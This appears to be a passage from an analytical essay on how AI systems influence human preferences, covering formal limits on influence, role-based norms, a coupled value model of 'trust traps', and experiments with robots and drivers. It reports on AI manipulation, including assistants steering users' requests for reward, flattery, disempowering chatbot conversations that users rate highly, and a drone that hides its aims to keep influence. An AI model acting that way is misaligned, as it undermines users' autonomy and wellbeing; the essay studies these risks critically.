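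A third condition, epistemic integrity, covers factual beliefs that shape preferences. The expected error in each of them must not increase:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\mathcal{E}(b_{t+1})\right] \le \mathcal{E}(b_t)$$

This combination rules out Bob's conversion, because conspiracy theories give him false beliefs. It permits the nudge that gets Diana off her couch, which involves no false claims and which she later approves of, provided that the limit on influence leaves room for a nudge.

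That limit compares the person's average preferences under the AI's policy π with those under a baseline $\pi_0$:

$$\Delta_\theta(t) = d\left(\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\theta_t],\, \mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[\theta_t]\right), \qquad \sum_{t=0}^{T} \Delta_\theta(t) \le B, \qquad \Delta_\theta(t) \le \delta_{\max}$$

The function $d$ measures distance, $B$ limits the total distance, and $\delta_{\max}$ limits the distance at any one time. The baseline can be something other than inaction. For an AI tutor, it could be what a human tutor would do.

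Suppose Alice would stay at θ = 0.8 under the baseline, and the assistant is equally likely to push her to 0.6 or to 1. Her average is still 0.8, so the formula gives zero influence. It could also give zero for a feed that pushed half its users to one extreme and half to the other. Carroll and colleagues define influence by comparing whole probability distributions, which would detect the change, and designers could do the same here.

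The cumulative limit has a different problem because it keeps counting a change long after it has happened. If B is 2.4 and the assistant makes a single, permanent shift of 0.2 in Alice's θ, counting that shift every month uses up the whole allowance in a year, even if she is glad of the change.

Under the fifth condition, empowerment, the AI should favour actions that keep a person's options open when it is unsure what she wants or her preferences are unstable. This would give Alice's assistant a reason to keep suggesting unfamiliar meals instead of settling on one diet. Kanwal and Tran describe this condition only in words, whereas they give formulas for the others.

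Designers and institutions would apply these tests, so they would choose the tolerances, the baseline and the distance measure. Kanwal and Tran suggest several measures, but nobody can observe $\theta_t$ or $b_t$ directly. A randomised trial would give a baseline for a group of users, but not for Alice. Kanwal and Tran also acknowledge that a no-intervention baseline is inadequate when a person is already on a harmful course, such as addiction.

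Endorsement is especially hard to measure because the easiest evidence to collect, users' approval, can be misleading. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) examined 1.5 million consumer conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude for signs that they might disempower the user, for example by confirming a belief that others were persecuting them or by writing a whole personal message that they appeared to send unchanged. Severe cases made up fewer than one in a thousand conversations, but were substantially more common on subjects such as relationships and lifestyle. Users gave higher ratings to conversations with more potential for disempowerment.

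The study measured the potential for users to lose control of their lives and did not establish that they had. A rating given during a chat also falls well short of reflective endorsement. But a developer who treated ratings as endorsement might select for the conversations that most need scrutiny.

Kanwal and Tran could reply that endorsement is only one of five conditions. An assistant that manufactures Alice's approval still has to avoid misleading her and stay within the limit on influence. This is a good reply if the soothing makes her underestimate the risks to her health. But if she knows the risks and has stopped caring about them, the main protection left is the influence limit, whose strength depends on a number someone has to choose.

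### Norms suited to the AI's role

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that an AI system aim to meet standards suited to its role, rather than aim to satisfy preferences. A general-purpose assistant would follow the ideal of a good assistant. It would still learn what Alice likes, because it needs that information to do its job.

They sketch what this ideal might include. A good assistant doesn't assume it knows a person's preferences or that they carry over from one setting to another. When a choice is hard, it helps her make an informed decision without claiming to know which option is best. It can put her values ahead of an immediate request, and it lets those values develop without manipulating them. It also respects other people, so it may refuse to help her harm someone. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think developers already do something like this, because raters in RLHF often judge answers by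 standards such as harmlessness and truthfulness.

Roles help explain the four cases. A teacher may assign a book that nobody in the class wants to read, and a therapist may question what a patient says she wants. People would object if a video feed did either without being asked. Considering the assistant's role also makes Alice's rule easier to handle, because a good assistant would help her keep a promise to herself and have a procedure for changing the promise.

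The role of assistant does not remove every incentive for an AI to influence people. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues warn about an assistant that earns a separate reward for each kind of instruction and maximises the total. If it earns 10 points for writing a shopping list and 3 for planning a diet, it gains by persuading a user to ask for shopping lists. They suggest building an AI that ranks outcomes against each other only when they follow the same sequence of instructions, so that it has no preference about what the user asks for. They say it is unclear how to do this at scale.

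Their list also raises Ammann's question again. They cite her work when they say that an assistant should let values change in acceptable ways, but they leave society to decide the details of the standards. The people affected would negotiate these standards, which in some cases could mean giving a group a veto or relying on the raters whom a particular harm affects most. *Positive Alignment* (2026) raises the same question of authority about systems designed to help people flourish. It lists several parties who might define flourishing, including individuals, communities, AI companies and democratic institutions, and does not settle when an AI may resist what a user says she wants.

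Norms of conduct are probably the easiest of these standards to check. An auditor can read a conversation and see whether the assistant made false claims, hid a commercial interest or ignored a request to stop. Random checks can still miss harm that affects only a few users.

An assistant can't earn permission to influence Alice by winning her over, because one satisfied user can't change a standard that many people agreed on. But influence over millions of users could eventually change what the public accepts, and the standard they negotiate would then reflect that influence. Ammann concedes a version of this point, since the people who judge which changes are legitimate already live within a culture that has shaped their values. A defender can reply that public standards change more slowly than one person's opinions, and that people who don't use the system can object. That protection works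 only if there are enough non-users and they have a say.

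## Models in which people and AI systems adapt to each other

An AI could shift the public standards meant to restrain it. How far it could shift them depends on how its effect on each user builds up and how the changes in users then alter the AI. Studying this requires a model in which both the users and the AI change.

A co-evolutionary model has two update rules, each containing the other side's state. Write $V_t$ for what a person values at step t, and $M_t$ for the AI's model of those values:

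$$V_{t+1} = F(V_t, M_t), \qquad M_{t+1} = G(M_t, V_t)$$

Removing $M_t$ from the rule for the person leaves an AI that only tracks her, while removing $V_t$ from the rule for the AI leaves one that pushes her towards a fixed position, as in the persuasion experiments.

A model with both rules may not be about values, because a person can gain a skill, switch strategy or revise a belief about the AI without changing what she wants.

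### The coupled value model

In the simplified example of Alice and her assistant, each closed a quarter of the gap between them until they met at θ = 0.6. The model that Tomašev and colleagues built at Google DeepMind adds an environment $E_t$, the values that would serve the person best in her present circumstances. Leaving out her friends and chance, the two rules are

$$V_{t+1} = V_t + \alpha(M_t - V_t) + w(E_t - V_t)$$

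$$M_{t+1} = M_t + \lambda(V_t - M_t).$$

Here w is how fast the person learns from her own experience, and λ is how fast the AI updates its model of her. The paper calls α "alignment strength", but in these equations it measures how strongly the AI's model influences the person. In the full simulations, values are lists of 60 numbers, and each of 1,000 people has an assistant, some friends and a small random tendency to explore.

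Suppose Alice's health is slowly improving, so the θ that would serve her best falls by a constant amount v each day. Her values and the assistant's model both lag behind it. After a while they also fall by v each day, so the distances between all three stay constant, which is enough to calculate them.

The assistant's model moves by λ(V − M) per step. For this to equal v, the gap between person and model has to be

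$$V - M = \frac{v}{\lambda}.$$

Alice moves by w(E − V) − α(V − M) per step, which must also equal v. Putting in the gap just found gives w(E − V) = v + αv/λ, so

$$E - V = \frac{\alpha + \lambda}{\lambda w}\, v.$$

Even without an assistant, she would lag behind her circumstances by v/w, because learning takes time. The assistant multiplies this lag by 1 + α/λ. Its model is an average of her past values, so it always trails her current values and pulls her back toward earlier ones.

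A lag of 40v means Alice holds the values that would have suited her 40 steps ago. The table gives the lags in steps, with w at its default of 0.05.

| Pull of the AI (α) | Speed of the AI's updates (λ) | Person's lag | AI model's lag | Gap between them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1 | 20 | 30 | 10 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 40 | 50 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 120 | 130 | 10 |
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 24 | 26 | 2 |

Suppose v is 0.002 per day and the θ that suits Alice has fallen to 0.40, at which the burger is the better meal. Without an assistant, her own θ would have reached 0.44 and she would already prefer the burger. With an assistant that pulls at α = 0.1, her θ is 0.48, and at α = 0.5 it is 0.64. She still prefers the salad in both cases.

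Faster updating removes most of this harm, as the last row of the table shows. But the derivation leaves out noise, so faster updating appears to have no drawback. An assistant with λ = 0.5 bases half of its estimate on the latest observation, so a single bad week would mislead it. Tomašev and colleagues also expect that rapid updates could make a real system oscillate.

### Close agreement can hide a shared error

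The gap between Alice's θ and her assistant's estimate of it does not depend on α. At α = 0.5, the assistant estimates her θ at 0.66 when it is 0.64. With no pull, it would estimate 0.46 when her θ is 0.44. A developer who checked the estimates against Alice's own answers would find an error of 0.02 in both cases, even though she is six times as far from the values that would suit her in the first case.

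The model also gives the probability that a person uses their assistant as exp(−5(V − M)²), which depends only on how well the assistant matches its user. At the drift speed in the example, Alice uses it 99.8% of the time whatever α is. If her circumstances changed five times as fast, she would still use it 95% of the time. At that speed, however, her utility, given by exp(−2(V − E)²), would fall from 92% of the maximum without any pull to about 6% at α = 0.5.

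Tomašev and colleagues call this a trust trap. In their simulations' update rule, the AI influences a person equally strongly however often she consults it, so heavy use doesn't increase its influence, although the name suggests that it does. Usage only determines how much of her utility comes from tasks that the AI does for her. If the AI's influence also depended on usage, people might escape the trap more easily, because someone who noticed a mismatch would use the AI less and so be influenced less. Flattery, which the paper models as a factor that shrinks the mismatch a user perceives, would make this escape harder.

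The model can be extended to assistants that people rely on for information. Suppose a fraction f of what Alice learns about her circumstances comes through the assistant, which presents the world in a way that fits its model of her. Her own learning then slows from w to w(1 − f), and the AI's pull grows from α to α + fw. If α and λ are both 0.1 and f is one half, her lag rises from 40 steps to 90.

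### Sudden changes

Circumstances can also change suddenly, for example because of a war or a new technology. Tomašev and colleagues simulated this by moving the environment 0.8 units in a random direction and counting the steps until average utility returned to 90% of its earlier level. Recovery took longer when the AI pulled harder, and much longer when α was above 0.25 and λ was below 0.1. Faster updating largely removed the difference.

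A more extreme test lasted 150 steps, with a shock of 1.5 units at step 30. A population with α = 0.1 recovered quickly. One with α = 0.5 was still far from the new environment at the end, and its use of AI stayed high throughout. The paper describes the second population as trapped and suggests that this state may persist.

The appendix to the same paper proves otherwise for the basic model. As long as α, λ and w are all positive, the effect of any shock dies away. With λ = 0.1 and w = 0.05, the equations imply that an average person covers half the distance to the new environment in about 14 steps without AI, 25 steps at α = 0.1 and 80 steps at α = 0.5. When the extreme test ended, 120 steps after the shock, the strongly influenced population would still have had about 37% of the distance to go, compared with 6% for the other. So it was recovering slowly, and a longer run would have shown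 it arriving. (The calculation leaves out friends because, as the paper proves, they don't affect the population's average when the same values would suit everyone.)

Slow recovery can still do great harm, since 80 steps might be 80 years if each step is a year. But it calls for a different remedy from a trap that nobody can leave. In this model, a permanent trap requires an AI that never updates. With λ = 0 the person settles at

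$$V = \frac{\alpha M + wE}{\alpha + w}.$$

If a θ of 0.4 would suit Alice but the assistant's estimate stays at 0.8, then with α at 0.1 her θ settles permanently at 0.67. An assistant with any positive λ would eventually let her reach 0.4.

Tomašev and colleagues propose an adaptive assistant that reduces its influence on a person's values when they are far from the values that suit her, and restores it once she has caught up. In their simulation, this change alone left the AI's model of her close to her old values, so the assistant drew her back towards them when its influence returned. Updating the model faster at the same time prevented this. Both adjustments depend on the distance between her current values and those that suit her, so the assistant would have to know which values suit her better than her current ones. The paper acknowledges that a real system would need proxy signals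 for this distance. An assistant that mistook its own opinion for the values that suit people would reduce its influence only when they were moving towards that opinion.

### From one person to a population

Lock-in of one person by one system becomes more serious if the same thing happens to everyone, because people also adapt to each other. Tomašev and colleagues consider two groups that different values would suit, at +1 and −1, in circumstances that don't change. Each person learns from her own circumstances and moves towards the people around her. Group 1 then settles at

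$$V_1 = \frac{w}{w + 2w_{\text{soc}}},$$

where $w_{\text{soc}}$ is the strength of social influence, and group 2 settles at the opposite value. With both strengths at 0.05, the groups end at +1/3 and −1/3. As social influence grows they both approach 0, which suits neither.

The paper calls this normative mode collapse and lists it among the main risks of aligning assistants to their users' past preferences. But the formula contains neither α nor λ. When circumstances don't change, each assistant's model comes to match its user and the assistant's pull on the user disappears, so the two groups would converge just as far if nobody had an assistant.

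AI does cause convergence in an extension where developers hold every assistant partly to one fixed set of values. If they hold it with strength $w_C$, each user feels a permanent pull towards those values, with strength

$$\alpha_C = \frac{\alpha\, w_C}{\lambda + w_C}.$$

Setting α, λ and $w_C$ to 0.1 gives $\alpha_C$ = 0.05. If the developers' values lie at 0, halfway between the groups, two groups with no contact settle at +1/2 and −1/2 instead of +1 and −1. With social influence, they settle at +1/4 and −1/4. This displacement is permanent, unlike the effect of a shock. Some of it may be welcome, since developers' fixed values include refusing to help with violence.

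People also help create the circumstances that they adapt to. Laws and customs change partly because the public's values do. In another extension, the environment has its own tendency to move at speed $v_0$, but is also drawn towards the population's average values with strength κ. Everything then moves at

$$v = \frac{v_0}{1 + \frac{\kappa}{w}\left(1 + \frac{\alpha}{\lambda}\right)}.$$

People slow institutions down, and assistants add to this by slowing people down. With κ and w at 0.05 and λ at 0.1, society moves at half of $v_0$ when the AI has no pull (α = 0), a third of $v_0$ at α = 0.1, and a seventh at α = 0.5.

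This makes the harm harder to see. At α = 0.5 with a fixed environment, people lagged by 120 times $v_0$. When institutions respond to them, the lag is only about 17 times $v_0$ (120/7), because the target has slowed down too. A survey would show that people are fairly well suited to their society, but not how much more that society might have changed. One way to find out would be to compare it with a society that used AI less, if such a society still existed.

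A population could be more vulnerable to outdated assistants if a few of its people are highly connected. When Tomašev and colleagues gave outdated assistants to 10% of people in a random network, the population's ability to follow its environment worsened by about 10%. In a network with a few highly connected people, giving those people outdated assistants did much more damage.

### Assumptions behind the lag

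These results depend on the assumption that there is a best set of values for each person's circumstances and that her experience reveals it. This is reasonable for Alice's diet if her health is improving, but much less so for moral questions. Someone who kept believing in equal rights while her society abandoned them would count as maladapted in this model, and an assistant that helped her adjust would score well. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that the model does not distinguish adaptive from harmful change, and that an anchor to past values might sometimes protect people.

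A second assumption is that the AI can only slow people down. The paper proves that total error rises with α for every positive α, so the best assistant has no pull. This follows from modelling an assistant whose only influence is towards the user's past. A real assistant could also tell Alice about a new medical finding or introduce her to a dish she had never heard of, which would increase w in the model. If an assistant with α and λ at 0.1 doubled her rate of learning from 0.05 to 0.1, her lag would fall from 40 steps to 20, the same as with no assistant. A larger increase would leave her better adapted than she would be alone.

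The paper doesn't fit any of its numbers to data about people, and a step in its model has no set length. The persuasion experiments can't supply a value for α either, because most of their effect had faded within months, while the model assumes a constant pull. V represents human values only because the paper defines it that way, and the equations would be the same if it stood for vocabulary or driving speed.

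I think the model is still useful for showing what to measure. It explains why an assistant's accuracy about its user is poor evidence that the assistant is harmless, and the explanation doesn't depend on the particular numbers.

### Partners who learn a shared code

In *Co-Alignment*, Li and Song (2025) object that RLHF treats human thinking as fixed, and propose that people and AI adapt to each other within limits. They tested this with a navigation game on an 8 × 8 grid. The AI moves but sees only the nine squares around it. Its partner sees the whole map and sends short messages, such as a compass direction, a number or a landmark. Both earn 50 points when the AI reaches the goal, and lose points for steps, collisions and long messages.

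Training changes both players' policies, with a penalty if either moves too far from where it began. Leaving out terms that simplify the messages, bring the two players' internal representations closer together and limit help from an instructor, training minimises

$$L_{\text{task}} + c_A\left[D(\pi_A, \pi_A^0) - \tau_A\right]_+ + c_H\left[D(\pi_H, \pi_H^0) - \tau_H\right]_+.$$

$L_{\text{task}}$ is lower when the players do better at the game. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far a policy's probabilities have moved from the original ones. Each τ is an allowance, and the brackets with a plus sign keep only the excess over it. Each c sets the size of a penalty.

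Suppose the partner at first uses a direction or a landmark equally often, and later uses directions 90% of the time. The divergence is then

$$0.9 \ln\frac{0.9}{0.5} + 0.1 \ln\frac{0.1}{0.5} \approx 0.37.$$

Using landmarks 90% of the time would give the same figure. The penalty limits how much the partner changes but not in which direction, so a lesson and a manipulation that change the partner equally would incur the same penalty.

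Li and Song report that pairs that adapted to each other reached the goal 85.5% of the time, compared with 70.3% when only the AI adapted. However, the "human" was a neural network with a table of signals that it could revise after receiving a message. The comparison system also lacked the instructor and the component that devised new messages, so its lower score may not be due to the partner's inability to adapt. Mutual adaptation was more than three times as high in the full system by the paper's own measure, but we can conclude little from this because the comparison system's partner was designed not to change.

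The paper's follow-up tests, which changed one part of the system at a time, such as the size of the allowances, raise a bigger doubt. The 15 variants succeeded only 3% to 16% of the time, and the paper does not explain why these rates are so far below the 85.5% in its main result. Until someone explains the gap, the main result is weak evidence even about simulated partners.

The partner in this experiment changes its strategy and signals, but its objective is always for the AI to reach the goal. The person's objective in an assistance game is fixed in the same way. Li and Song tested episodes of at most 80 steps. They say that longer co-evolution remains unexplored and that the limits on AI's influence over human thinking need wider debate.

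### Drivers who learn to ignore a robot

*A Unified Framework for Robots that Influence Humans over Long-Term Interaction* (Sagheb, Parekh and colleagues, 2025) describes experiments with real people. It counts a robot as influencing someone only if the person's changed behaviour also raises the robot's reward. Carroll and colleagues' definition has no such condition.

In the first experiment, people shared simulated roads with an autonomous car that tried to slow them down, for example by merging in front of them. The car assumed that they would respond in the same way each time. Of the 55 participants, 45 chose online whether to yield or pass, and 10 drove with a steering wheel and pedals. Everyone met the car 12 times each on a highway, at an intersection and at a roundabout. At first people often gave way, but by the end they passed the car more often or drove further in the same time.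 The drivers had practised beforehand until they consistently reached expert scores, so they probably didn't improve just by learning to steer.

To describe this, Sagheb and colleagues let two things change in the person. One is her present strategy z, such as driving defensively. The other, φ, is the rule by which she picks her next strategy:

$$z_{t+1} = g_s(s_t, a^R_t, a^H_t, z_t, \varphi_t), \qquad \varphi_{t+1} = g_l(s_t, a^R_t, a^H_t, \varphi_t)$$

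Here $s_t$ is the situation on the road, and $a^R_t$ and $a^H_t$ are the robot's and the person's actions. A driver whose φ is "slow down when the car merges" may switch to "speed up when the car merges" after several merges. The robot observes her actions, updates its beliefs about z and φ, and uses both to plan. Each therefore responds to the other, though the robot's reward function never changes.

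Computing the best plan is often impractical, so the experiment used a simpler version. A drone's path kept crossing that of a person carrying blocks. Here φ is what the person believes about the drone's reward, and the drone gains by keeping her uncertain. It switched at random between giving way early and giving way late. Eleven people met this drone 25 times and a predictable one 25 times. The unpredictable drone spent much less time backing away from them than the predictable one did.

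Another 20 people drove alongside three versions of the car, meeting each one 30 times on a highway and 30 times at an intersection. The car that modelled both kinds of change slowed people down more than a predictable car or one with random noise added to its movements. At the intersection, it also had fewer collisions than either. The statistical tests seem to treat each driver's repeated encounters as independent, so the evidence is probably weaker than the reported p-values suggest.

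Participants in these studies changed their strategies and, with the drone, their beliefs about what the robot was trying to do. They wanted to make progress and avoid crashing just as much at the end as at the start. The experiments therefore don't show values changing in either direction.

These results do count against the constant pull in the model of Tomašev and colleagues, because people learned within a dozen encounters to resist a car that was getting in their way. They might be slower to resist an assistant whose influence they enjoy, because nothing would prompt them to look for it. The drone experiment also suggests that a system can keep its influence by hiding its aims. An assistant that hid its aims from Alice would fail most of the standards proposed for legitimate influence, even if she ended up eating well.

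### Bidirectional alignment

"Bidirectional alignment" is also the name of a research programme. Shen, Knearem and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Interaction Alignment*, describe it as a continuous process in which people and AI adapt to each other. One direction is the familiar task of steering AI towards human goals and values, and the other is helping people to engage critically with AI systems, correct them and "evolve alongside" them. The programme draws on human–computer interaction, the study of how people use technology. A 2025 workshop on bidirectional alignment received more than 100 submissions.

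The paper proposes a further workshop and contains no model or experiment. It raises the questions of how to measure alignment that runs in both directions and what kinds of interface would let people shape an AI's behaviour as they use it. McKinlay and colleagues also concluded that alignment is an ongoing process, based on their review of research published up to November 2023.

On the human side, Shen and colleagues mostly want to change skills. Someone who learns to notice and correct her assistant's outdated picture of her becomes a better user without wanting anything new. In the coupled value model, this raises λ, and learning to discount the assistant's suggestions would lower α. "Evolving alongside" AI could also include changes in values, but the proposal doesn't say which of these would count as success. Without that criterion, a population that had come to want whatever its assistants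 offered would look perfectly aligned in both directions.

| Work | What changes in the person | What changes in the AI | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tomašev and colleagues | Values | Its model of her values | Mathematics and simulation |
| Li and Song | Strategy and signals | Strategy and signals | Simulated partners |
| Sagheb and colleagues | Strategy, and beliefs about the robot | Its beliefs about her, and its actions | Simulations and experiments with people |
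| Shen and colleagues | Mainly skill | Its behaviour | None yet |

The only model in the table with changing values has no human data, and the only experiments with people involved values that stayed the same. One way to bring the two closer would be to let α in the coupled value model change with experience, as φ does for the drivers. If Alice noticed her assistant's pull and learned to discount it, so that α fell from 0.5 to 0.1, her lag would shrink from 120 steps to 40. If she came to trust the assistant more because it agreed with her, α would rise, and the trap the paper describes would become a feedback loop. Which of these happens depends on how people behave, which can't be derived from the equations.
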